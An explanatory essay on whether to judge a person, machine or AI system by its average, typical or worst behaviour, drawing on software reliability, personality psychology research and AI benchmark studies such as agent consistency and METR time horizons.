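# Judging a system by its average, typical or worst act

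## What a record of behaviour contains and how it is summarised

People, machines and computer programs act differently in different circumstances, yet most judgements of them end in a single label, such as a careful driver, a dependable pump or a language model that is 90% accurate. The label depends on whether one judges by how the thing acts on average, how it usually acts, or the worst it has done or could do. These summaries often disagree, most of all when bad acts are rare and serious, as with a surgeon who makes one grave mistake in a thousand operations. Computer scientists debate the choice between average-case and worst-case analysis, and engineers, psychologists and moral philosophers have their own versions of the debate.

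### Systems, inputs and acts

The *system* is the person, machine, program or AI model being judged. An *input* is the set of circumstances the system responds to, and an *act* is one thing it does in response to one input. If the system is a receptionist at a dental surgery, each phone call is an input, and what she does about the call is an act.

Suppose her log for one week lists 200 calls. In 80, the caller wanted to book an appointment, in 70 to move one, and in 48 to query a bill. The other two callers were in acute pain. Each call has a score beside it, the number of minutes before the caller got the right answer. The score is one for a booking, two for a change, five for a bill, and sixty for the callers in pain, whom she put at the back of the queue. This log, with an input and an act on every line, is a *record*. The shares of the four kinds of call (40%, 35%, 24% and 1%) are that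 week's *input distribution*.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, record software behaviour in the same way. They divide continuous operation, such as that of a telephone exchange, into separate runs that each turn a set of input values into a set of outputs, and they count a failure whenever the outputs depart from the requirements. They call the input distribution, which consists of the inputs and their relative frequencies, the "operational profile".

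Compiling a record of behaviour takes a good deal of judgement, even before anyone does arithmetic on it. The compiler has to decide where one act ends and the next begins, and how bad each act was. Musa and Ackerman, for example, sort failures into classes of severity. The compiler also has to decide which inputs count as the same kind, which is harder than it seems because an input on which a program runs correctly can differ by a single bit out of thousands from one on which it fails.

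### Three summaries

Write q(x) for the share of inputs that are of kind x, and h(x) for the expected harm on that kind, meaning the mean harm over many runs. The *average* is then

average = Σₓ q(x) · h(x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of input. If minutes of waiting stand for harm, the receptionist's average is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.9 minutes. No caller waited 2.9 minutes. The two callers in pain account for about a fifth of the figure, although they made only one call in a hundred.

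An average depends on both the system and the input distribution, because q(x) is part of the sum. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) accordingly treats an algorithm's average performance as relative to one stated distribution of inputs. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the example of a program that rolls a die and compares the outcome with each possibility in turn to find the right block of code. With a fair die, the program performs 7.2 basic operations on average and ten at worst. If the die is loaded, the average has to be recalculated, but the worst case is still ten as long as a six remains possible.

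The *typical act* is either the mode, which is the most common act, or the median, which is the middle act when all are ranked. At least half of the acts score at or below the median, and at least half score at or above it. The receptionist's mode is one minute and her median is two. If the callers in pain had waited ten hours instead of one, neither number would change, but the average would rise from 2.9 minutes to 8.3. Finding the mode requires only sorting the acts into kinds, while the median requires ranking them and the average requires a number for every act.

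For the worst act there are two definitions, which people easily confuse:

worst observed act = max hᵢ, over the acts i = 1, …, n in the record

worst possible act = max harm, over every input the system could receive and every act it could produce in response

The worst observed act can be no worse than the worst possible one, and it is usually milder. For example, some computer programs, such as an airbag controller, must always finish before a deadline, so engineers need to know the longest time they could take. According to *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008), engineers in most of industry run the program on a set of test cases and note the longest time. That figure is generally lower than the true maximum, because there are too many possible executions to try them all and nobody knows in general which input is the slowest. The alternative is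 to analyse a simplified model of the program and derive an upper bound, which is usually too high. Wilhelm and colleagues complain that their field had not always distinguished worst-case times from estimates of them.

The receptionist's worst observed act is making someone wait sixty minutes. The log does not show what she would do if a caller reported a fire.

### Two sources of variation

The scores in a record vary partly because the inputs vary. A receptionist takes longer to sort out a bill than a booking, for example. Scores also vary because the same input can lead to different acts on different occasions, as when the receptionist is slower on a Friday afternoon. Language models normally choose their words partly at random. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for the stability of AI reasoning, reports that their answers change from run to run even with that randomness set to zero.

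A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the two exactly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to tests of language models:

total variance = variance across inputs of the expected score + mean variance across repeated runs on one input

Measuring the last term, run-to-run variation, requires giving the system the same input again. This is difficult with people because, as Wang remarks, humans cannot completely forget what they thought before. The closest substitute is to wait a long time and not tell them that the input is a repeat. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, did this with 72 examiners, giving each 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their decisions that two prints did, or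 did not, come from the same finger. They repeated their mistakes much less often. Of 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match, the same examiner did so again in 68, or 30%. None of four false matches recurred, but four is too few to support a conclusion. The changes of mind also clustered on particular pairs of prints, so run-to-run variation depended on the input.

How much of the total variation comes from each source differs a great deal across systems and tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so most of the variation came from the problems. They caution that they had set the models' randomness fairly low and that their benchmark had few problems of medium difficulty.

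*Bank-World* (2026) tests AI agents on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. The model Gemini passed 19 tasks on only some attempts and did not pass any task every time. Opus passed 11 tasks on only some attempts, passed six every time and never passed the other eight.

### Two systems with the same three summaries

Whether a system is fit for use can depend on whether its failures are tied to particular inputs or occur by chance from run to run. For example, two systems might handle requests, with harm scored 0 for a success and 100 for a failure. System A has a 1% chance of failing on every request. System B always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the total, and never fails on anything else.

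A's expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 on each kind of request, so its average is 1. B's expected harm is 100 on the bad kind and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. Both typically do no harm, and each one's worst act has a harm of 100.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 1 | 1 |
| Typical harm | 0 | 0 |
| Worst harm | 100 | 100 |
| Average harm if the bad kind becomes half of all requests | 1 | 50 |
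| Chance that one retry of a failed request succeeds | 99% | 0% |

If the bad kind grows from 1% of requests to half and neither system changes, A's average harm stays at 1, because its expected harm is the same on every kind of request. B's average harm rises to 0.5 × 100 = 50, and B no longer has one typical act, because harms of 0 and 100 are equally common.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female. It was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues note that its accuracy would rise sharply if it were tested only on light-skinned faces, though its ability would be the same. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes a main problem of reliability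 testing for software in general, which is that each result holds for only one operational profile.

Retrying also helps with A but not with B. A request that A has failed will succeed on the next attempt 99 times in 100, so a single retry cuts A's average harm from 1 to 0.01, if somebody notices the failure before it does damage. Sending the bad kind of request elsewhere reduces B's harm to zero, but somebody must first identify which kind it is.

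Systems A and B both produce 99% zeros and 1% hundreds, so any statistic computed from the scores alone is the same for both, including the variance (99) and the tail average, which is the mean over only the worst given fraction of acts. But all of A's variance lies between runs on the same input, and all of B's lies between inputs. To see this, one has to look at the inputs as well as the scores, or run the same input twice. Even one retry of a failed input is strong evidence, because the probability of a second failure is 1% with A and 100% with B.

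Researchers who test AI systems have run into the same difficulty. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They therefore run each task several times, take the success rate p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. A would score 0.96 and B a perfect 1, since a system can be consistently wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias, a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, from variance, a tendency towards inconsistent ones. B's errors are all bias, and A's are almost all variance.

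Worst-case analysis in computer science does distinguish A from B, but only because it defines the worst case differently. For an algorithm that makes random choices, Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, allows performance on an input to be measured as the probability of a correct answer. The worst case is then the input with the lowest probability. On their worst inputs, A succeeds 99% of the time and B never does. But this calculation requires a success rate for each kind of input, which the record of a single worst act does not provide.

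Real systems can resemble either of the two, and one system can resemble both. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small language model solved 8% of a set of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If every problem had carried the same 8% chance, 32 independent attempts would have solved about 93%, so these failures were much like A's. The same model solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, even in 32 attempts. Mixtures are also common. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an AI agent tried to repair real bugs in Python programs, and a plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failures.

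The most damaging mistake is to prepare for one kind of failure and meet another. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and a related number became too large for the format the software used to store it. There was a backup unit, but it ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier. According to the Inquiry Board, the whole design focused mainly on random failures, for which a backup unit is a sensible precaution.

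Someone judging a system from its record can go by the average, the typical act or the worst act. They can also reject a single label and ask for a profile, which describes what the system does for each kind of input. The choice depends on who chooses the inputs, what a limited test reveals about rare acts, what one bad act shows about the system, and how frequency and severity should combine.

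## The case for the average

People who bear the results of many acts usually care about the total, which is the average multiplied by the number of acts. The receptionist's 200 calls, at an average of 2.9 minutes, kept callers waiting for a total of 580 minutes. Multiplying her median or her worst call by 200 gives the wrong total, 400 minutes for the median and 12,000 for the worst call. If the surgery is choosing between two receptionists who would take the same calls, the one with the lower average will waste less of the callers' time, whatever their medians and worst calls are.

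Averages are also easy to combine. If the next week has 300 calls averaging 2.4 minutes, the average for the fortnight is (580 + 720) / 500 = 2.6 minutes. The two weekly medians aren't enough to calculate the fortnight's median.

The average predicts total harm reliably only over a large number of acts. System A, in the earlier example, fails at random on 1% of requests and does 100 units of harm each time. Over 100 requests, its expected total is 100, but the standard deviation is also about 100, so a total of zero or 200 would be unsurprising. Over a million requests, the expected total is a million and the standard deviation is about 10,000, or 1% of that total. The prediction also holds only while the mix of requests stays the same.

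The average also uses every observation, which helps because a single act is a poor measure of whoever performs it. If the chance influences on a receptionist's calls are independent from call to call, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of an average of n calls is that of a single call divided by √n. For example, if the standard deviation is three minutes for single calls, it is 0.6 minutes for averages of 25 calls.

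In everyday life, too, people often want to know how someone behaves on the whole. *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a W. W. Norton personality textbook, gives the example of choosing a roommate or an employee. What that person will do at one moment depends on the circumstances, so it is more useful to know how they act in general.

### Epstein's argument from aggregation

Psychologists long disputed whether people do act in some way "in general". Researchers put the same people in several situations and calculated the correlation between their behavior in each pair of situations. For honesty, for example, the correlation is close to 1 if the people who are most honest in one situation are also the most honest in the other, and close to 0 if honesty in one doesn't predict honesty in the other.

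*Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas, 2009) reviews four of the studies, all of which found low correlations. Hartshorne and May (1928) gave thousands of schoolchildren a battery of honesty tests and found an average correlation of about .26 between them. A child who cheated much more than average on one test typically did not steal much more than average on another. Newcomb (1929) measured introversion and extraversion in 51 "problem boys" and found a correlation of .14. Dudycha (1936) found .19 for the punctuality of 307 college students in six situations, including coming to class, breakfast and church. Peake (1982) followed 63 undergraduates for ten weeks and found averages of .08 for conscientiousness and .05 for friendliness.

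Such correlations are of little use for prediction. Predicting students' punctuality at church from their punctuality at breakfast, with a correlation of .19, gives errors only about 2% smaller than guessing the group average for everybody. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued from results like these that behaviour varies too much across situations for broad traits to describe it.

Another psychologist, Seymour Epstein, replied in 1979 and in a series of later papers that low correlations between single acts were to be expected. Nobody would judge an intelligence test by how well one question correlates with another, because a single question measures intelligence badly. He argued that a single act is the same kind of measurement, made up of a true score and an error. Averaging many acts tends to cancel the errors, leaving the person's true score.

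Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, write that many factors can influence a response on any one occasion, so a person may look inconsistent from one occasion to the next and still show a stable pattern over several. They credit Epstein with showing, for a number of kinds of response, that averaging over more occasions increases reliability.

How fast it should climb follows from a much older result, the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose that every act's score has a variance of 1 and that any two acts by the same person have the same correlation, r. The sum of K scores then has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r. The covariance between that sum and the sum of another K scores is K²r, because there are K² pairs with one score from each set. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two sums, which is also the correlation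 between the two averages:

correlation between averages = K r / (1 + (K − 1) r)

With r = .2 and K = 25, this is 5 / 5.8, or about .86. A psychologist who averaged 25 acts for each person could predict the average of another 25 with errors about half as large as if they had guessed the group average for everyone. Even Peake's .05 for friendliness would rise to .57 with 25 acts.

Epstein did not rely on the formula at first. When Mischel and Peake dismissed his findings in 1982 as only what the formula predicted, he answered that real life rarely meets the formula's assumptions, so researchers have to test the effect of averaging on real data. By 1986 he was using the formula himself and wrote that, if there was some true relation, enough averaging could produce a correlation of 1.00.

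### Vranas's replies

Vranas, a philosopher, thinks Epstein's original view was right. He more broadly wants to show that people are almost never justified in calling anyone good or bad, and Epstein's argument is an obstacle to this because it appears to make character measurable.

He objects that the analogy with measurement assumes what it is supposed to prove. A table has one length, so the average of many rough readings comes close to it. But if a girl is honest at school and dishonest at parties, she has two true scores, and better measurement would only make the gap between them clearer. Psychologists who denied that behaviour was consistent across situations claimed that people are like this girl.

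The formula contains a similar assumption, that all pairs of situations have the same correlation, however alike or unlike they are. Vranas supposes instead that honesty in two school situations correlates at .3, and likewise in two party situations, but that honesty at school and honesty at a party correlate at only .1. The more general formula is

correlation between averages = K r(between) / (1 + (K − 1) r(within))

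As K grows, this approaches r(between) / r(within), which is .1 / .3 = 1/3. Watching the girl at school for longer would not raise it above that limit.

He also points out that an average is easier to predict than a single act. Even if the Spearman-Brown assumptions hold, the correlation between an average of K acts and one further act is √K r / √(1 + (K − 1) r), which cannot exceed √r. When r is .2, the ceiling is about .45, because measuring the person better does not make the single act any less noisy.

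| Acts averaged (K) | Correlation with another average of K acts (r = .2) | Correlation with one further act (r = .2) | Correlation with an average from another setting (.3 within, .1 between) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 | .10 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 | .23 |
| 25 | .86 | .42 | .30 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 | .33 |

Epstein had written that almost all of the low correlations came from single items of behaviour. But Vranas also cites correlations between averages, which Hartshorne and colleagues had published in 1930 and which both sides in the dispute tended to overlook. Hartshorne and colleagues combined 23 tests of deception into one score, and did the same with five tests of cooperation, four of inhibition and five of persistence. The correlations between these four scores ranged from .049 to .361.

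This is good evidence against a general trait of good character, which is what Vranas cares about. It is weaker evidence against Epstein, because the scores measured different things, and a child could be reliably honest and reliably uncooperative. A fairer test of Epstein would correlate the average of half the honesty tests with the average of the other half. If all the honesty tests correlated at .26, the formula would predict a correlation of about .89 between two sets of 23 tests.

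The limit of 1/3 also depends on numbers that Vranas chose as an illustration. If honesty correlated at .3 within a setting and .25 between settings, the limit would be .83, which would fit Epstein's view fairly well. The actual limit has to be measured, and it may differ from one trait to another. Vranas does note that correlations tend to be higher between similar situations than between dissimilar ones, as Hartshorne and May had found.

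Epstein's main point still holds. Low correlations between single acts do not prove that people have no general tendencies, and an average over many acts can be a good guide to another average over the same mix of situations. An employer who has recorded a clerk's arrival times for a month has a good idea of how punctual he will be next month. She cannot infer from those records whether he will be punctual for church or late next Tuesday. Vranas thinks this is also why people feel they know their friends so well, since they mostly see them in a few recurring situations.

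The same distinction shows up in AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured 318 features of behaviour, such as how often an agent plans or uses certain kinds of word, in 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models. After adjusting the scores for the task and the software around the model, they split each model's runs on a given task into two halves, correlated the averages of the halves, and corrected the result with the Spearman-Brown formula for K = 2. The corrected correlation was at least .7 for 179 of the features.

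Next, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the 179 features that were reliable within a task carried over to other tasks. They compared the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, and required a mean correlation of at least .3, which is fairly lenient. About a third of the features failed. Of the 118 that passed, 79 also distinguished the models from one another. These are features of working style and language, and harmful acts may be more or less consistent.

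### What an average hides

An average can be a score that no act ever had, like the receptionist's 2.9 minutes. Suppose an agency rates each of an interpreter's assignments from 0 to 10, and half of them score 10 and the other half 0. Her average is 5, the same as a colleague who scores 5 on every assignment, but the agency should treat the two differently. If the first interpreter scores 10 in French and 0 in Finnish, the agency can double her average by sending her only French work. It can't raise her colleague's average this way, because the colleague scores 5 on every kind of assignment.

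Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that whoever reports the result of an AI test should keep as much detail as a later use will require.

Strength in one area can also hide failure in another. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, discusses software that reads invoices and bank statements. Developers often judge this software by the share of characters or words it gets wrong. On that measure, misreading a letter in a paragraph of text counts about as much as losing a minus sign or adding a zero that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

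Giving the important items more weight helps, but Lonkar proves that it cannot solve the problem. Suppose a system's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on several dimensions, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Whichever dimension is critical, call its weight w. If system A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others, its overall score is 1 − w. If system B scores b on every dimension, where b is more than 0 but less than 1 − w, its overall score is b. A therefore scores higher than B, although A fails completely on the critical dimension and B does not.

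Suppose system A scores 0 on reading amounts correctly, the critical dimension, and 1 on everything else. If the critical dimension has a weight of .1, A scores .9 overall and can beat a system that scores .8 on everything. Raising the weight to .5 lowers A's score to .5, which still beats a system that scores .4 on everything. Lonkar calls this "compensatory masking". The proof shows that such pairs are possible under any set of weights, but not that they are common. Where abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in people, a high average that includes a zero will be rare.

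A better defence of the average is that A and B are scored on ability, while the case for the average was about harm. If the calculation weights each error by its full harm and its actual frequency, a payment with an extra zero counts far more than a misspelt word. The average then gives the right total without hiding anything that affects it. Lonkar defines a system's operational risk this way, as its expected loss.

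The reply is sound if somebody knows how serious each kind of error is and is willing to trade one kind against another. Often nobody knows, and some harms are irreversible, so later successes cannot make up for them. Lonkar's solution is to set a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as amounts, signs and account numbers, and to reject any system that exceeds any of these limits. The overall score can then be used to rank the remaining systems.

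One can also replace the ordinary average with one that is less forgiving. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from a set of published scores for AI models on ten cognitive abilities, which its compilers had combined by taking the arithmetic mean. GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 58% in spite of a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati thinks that general intelligence requires some competence in every ability, so that brilliance at mathematics should not make up for having no memory. He uses the generalised mean

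M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and a lower p penalises weak scores more heavily. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% and its harmonic mean was 0. The 16% deserves some suspicion, since the geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero. Fourati gets a positive number because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and a constant ten thousand times larger would have raised the result to about 40%. The harmonic mean was also 0 for the older GPT-4, whose ordinary average was 27%, so it doesn't show any of the progress between the two models. Fourati agrees that the strictest versions are too harsh, and he prefers to average M(p) over the range from −1 to 1,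 which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Whether any of these figures is better than 58% depends on whether the task needs all ten abilities.

### Average on every measurement at once

Averages over several dimensions can mislead in another way, as Daniels (1952) showed in *The "Average Man"?* with data from the US Air Force. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at its Aero Medical Laboratory, wanted to discourage engineers from designing for a man of average size. He took the records of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten body measurements useful in designing clothes. (The study is sometimes remembered as being about cockpits, and he did remark that cockpit measurements would have given much the same results.) Daniels counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that covers the middle 25 to 30% of men.

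Daniels then eliminated men one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were about average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these had an average sleeve length too. Adding crotch height left 73 men, and adding the vertical circumference of the trunk left 28. Adding hips, neck, waist and thighs in turn left 12, 6, 3 and 2. Neither of the last two men had an average crotch length, so nobody was average on all ten.

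Much of this result follows from multiplication. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, the shares that Daniels gives for each would imply that only about one man in 350,000 was average on all of them. Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, and 73 men were average on the first four measurements, compared with the 22 or so expected by chance. But the relation was too weak for any man to be average on all ten.

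The result also depends on how wide a range counts as average. If Daniels had counted everyone within a full standard deviation of the mean, roughly 68% of men would have been average on each measurement, and about 90 men would have been average on all ten even if the measurements were unrelated. He admitted that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, but his was practical because the range for most measurements was as wide as a full clothing size.

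The ten averages are still correct, and multiplying the mean height by 4,063 gives the men's combined height. The mistake is to expect one man to match all ten averages, or to design for such a man. A doorway built to the men's average height makes every taller man stoop, whereas one designed for a man of six foot one lets 95% of the men walk through upright. The same problem arises with acts scored on several scales. A receptionist whose calls are on average fairly quick, friendly and accurate may seldom handle a call that is all three. Daniels observed that the average man is "a very rare specimen", although people take him to be the most common one in a group.

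## The case for the typical act

Someone about to phone the dental surgery will make one call, so the total waiting time of 200 callers matters little to them. They want to know how long they will probably wait, and the typical act is usually a better guide to this than the average. If a guess counts only when it is exactly right, the best guess is the mode, one minute, which is correct for 40% of calls. If every minute of error counts equally, the best guess is the median, two minutes, which gives a mean error of 1.70 minutes, compared with 2.15 for the average of 2.9 minutes. Raising a guess increases the error on every call below it and reduces the error on every call above it, and these effects balance in the middle of the record when calls are ordered by wait. The average is the best guess only if errors are squared, so that one very bad guess outweighs many slightly bad ones.

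A freak event also has little effect on the typical act. The receptionist's median would be two minutes even if the callers in pain had waited ten hours. A summary's breakdown point is the share of false entries it can withstand. This is about half for the median and zero for the average, since one sufficiently extreme entry can move the average anywhere. The median's resistance is an advantage when the odd entry has nothing to do with the receptionist, like a typing error or a dead phone line, but a drawback when she caused the delay herself.

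The typical act is also close to what people mean by words such as "punctual". Suppose a clerk arrives on time on 19 days out of 20 and is four hours late on the other, when his train breaks down. His colleague is 12 minutes late every day. Both are 12 minutes late on average, but most people would call only the first one punctual. Some words work differently, as when a person is called a murderer after a single killing, but many trait words describe what a person usually does.

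### Fleeson's studies of everyday behaviour

If people's behaviour is as changeable as the low correlations between situations suggest, they may not have a usual way of acting. The psychologist William Fleeson investigated this in three studies, reported in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001). The studies followed people for two to three weeks using experience sampling, in which participants report on their behaviour several times a day as they go about their lives. Participants in such studies rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on each of five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. The distribution of a person's ratings for each trait shows how often they acted at each level.

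The distributions were so wide that the typical participant regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. Fleeson explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that one person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than average behaviour varied between people. It varied as much as the person's emotions, which few people think of as fixed traits.

Later research has found much the same. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* attributes 18% to 33% of the variance in such ratings to differences between people, and the remaining 67% to 82% to variation within each person. In standard deviations, a person's ratings vary over time about 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as ratings vary between people.

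Yet each person's average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson correlated people's average ratings for one week with their averages for another. The correlations were typically around .9, which he ranks among the highest in psychology.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both findings can be true. A between-person share of .18 to .33 is also the expected correlation between two single ratings by the same person. Five ratings a day add up to 35 a week, and the formula predicts that weekly averages of that many ratings will correlate at .88 to .95. Fleeson concluded that both sides in the dispute about traits had been right, since traits predict how someone acts over a week very well but predict what they are doing at a given moment poorly.

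The evidence for the typical act is slightly indirect, because Fleeson's "central point" is a weekly average, not a median or a mode. The three are close when a distribution has one peak and is roughly symmetrical. According to *How Stable, Really?*, Fleeson and Gallagher later used all three to measure the centre. The participants also rated themselves, so a fixed idea of their own character could have made their weeks look more alike than they were.

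### Keeping the centre and the spread

Two people can have the same typical level of extraversion, say 4 out of 7, even if one stays between 3 and 5 and the other ranges from 1 to 7. Fleeson found stable differences between people in how much they vary and in the shape of their distributions. Part of the variation in extraversion reflected how strongly each person reacted to cues in the situation. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* concludes that the average level is an incomplete indicator of personality, and that a person should be described by the whole distribution.

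Fleeson and his colleague Eranda Jayawickreme developed this idea into whole trait theory. In *Whole Trait Theory*, a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's momentary behaviour, including both its centre and its spread. The explanatory part consists of the mental processes that produce the behaviour, such as the person's goals and how they interpret a situation. A woman who is talkative at parties and quiet in seminars might want to make friends in one place and to learn something in the other. The theory therefore treats her changes of behaviour as part of her extraversion, whereas a simple measurement model would treat them as error around a true score. (Other psychologists describe such changes as if-then patterns, which tie each kind of situation to a kind of act.)

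Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the theory to AI in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They instructed language models to be, for instance, highly extraverted or introverted, and had them hold four kinds of conversation with a neutral partner. In small talk, the "extravert" used 17.6 words per sentence and the "introvert" 14.2. In a dispute over a refund, the figures were 15.5 and 14.0, so the difference shrank by more than half, but the "extravert" still used longer sentences.

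Han and colleagues suggest that this may be the kind of adaptation people show rather than inconsistency. The figures fit the descriptive part of whole trait theory, because the label predicts which agent is wordier but not by how much. They are weaker evidence for the explanatory part, because a model could learn the style of a refund dispute from its training text without having any goals in the dispute.

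### Records with no typical act

Fleeson's own account has an exception for people who act introverted and extraverted about equally often. He writes that it would be "rather pointless" to call such a person extraverted. They may have two clusters of behaviour and rarely act in between.

In these cases, a few acts can change the median sharply. Suppose a comedian's shows either go wonderfully, scoring 10, or fall flat, scoring 0. After 101 shows, 51 have scored 0 and 50 have scored 10, so his median is 0. Two more good shows raise his median to 10, because he now has 52 tens and 51 zeros, but raise his average only from 4.95 to 5.05. If he had equal numbers of good and bad shows, the usual convention would put his median at 5, a score he has never had.

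The mode has a different weakness, since it depends on how finely one sorts the acts. Bookings are the receptionist's most common kind of call, with 80 out of 200. If she logged bookings for new and existing patients separately, with 40 of each, changes of appointment would become the most common kind, with 70.

Even when a system has a clear typical act, almost half of its record can get worse without changing that act. The receptionist could have left the 50 of her 200 callers who were in pain or had a query about a bill waiting until the surgery closed, and her median would still be two minutes. This matters most when the same people get the bad acts every time. A ticket machine that rejects all foreign bank cards may work for 90% of passengers. Its typical act is then to sell a ticket, but a visitor from abroad who relied on that description could miss the train.

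### What people call normal

Bear and Knobe (2017) argue in *Normality* that people's idea of the normal mixes what is common with what is good. A colleague who is asked how the receptionist normally behaves may therefore not describe the typical act.

They ran four studies. One compared people's estimates of the average amount of everyday activities, such as watching television, with the amounts they considered ideal and normal. The normal amount tended to fall between the other two. So someone who believes that people watch four hours a day on average, and that two would be ideal, will tend to say that a normal amount is somewhere between two and four hours. Two other studies found a similar mixture of the average and the ideal in how people use adjectives such as "large" and in what they regard as a good example of a category.

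People might just have been repeating opinions about television picked up elsewhere, so in the last study Bear and Knobe taught participants about an unfamiliar category, including how common and how good its different forms were. The participants again combined the two kinds of information when they judged what was normal.

A report of someone's normal behaviour is therefore likely to lean towards what the speaker thinks the person should do. If a nurse washes her hands before seeing half of her patients, a colleague who knows this may still give a higher figure for what is normal. An employer who wants to know the typical act has to count recorded acts.

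### Typical and best performance

The record can mislead if it comes from a test, because people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, set out three conditions for measuring somebody's best performance. The workers must know that they are being evaluated, they must accept an instruction to do their best, and the test must be short enough for them to keep up the effort. An ordinary working day may meet none of these conditions.

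One study compared typical and maximum performance in more than a thousand supermarket cashiers. Typical performance was their speed and accuracy over ordinary shifts, as recorded by the stores' electronic tills. Maximum performance was how well they did when ringing up a standard set of groceries as a test. The correlations between the two were low, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work.

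Sackett and his colleagues attribute the difference to motivation. When everyone is trying hard, differences in speed come mostly from ability, but on an ordinary shift they also come from how hard each cashier chooses to work. A short test is also a noisy measure, which would lower the correlation even if effort never changed.

The right measure depends on the job. A supermarket needs to know how fast a cashier works on an ordinary day, so it should look at their everyday work at the tills. A lifeboat crew needs to know how fast someone can row when a ship is sinking, and their pace in routine training could be a poor guide to that.

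### AI time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of task it succeeds at half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, and the model usually works several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

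log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are numbers fitted to each model. The time horizon at any success rate is the value of t at which p equals that rate. The typical result changes from success to failure at the 50% horizon, because the model succeeds more than half the time on shorter tasks and less than half the time on longer ones.

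There is often no typical result near that length. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again is likely to help only with the mixed third.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks.

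The horizons for 80% success are much shorter. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. The 50% horizon was thus about 5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and 14 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratio for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% falls in that range, its 80% horizon is roughly two to five hours.

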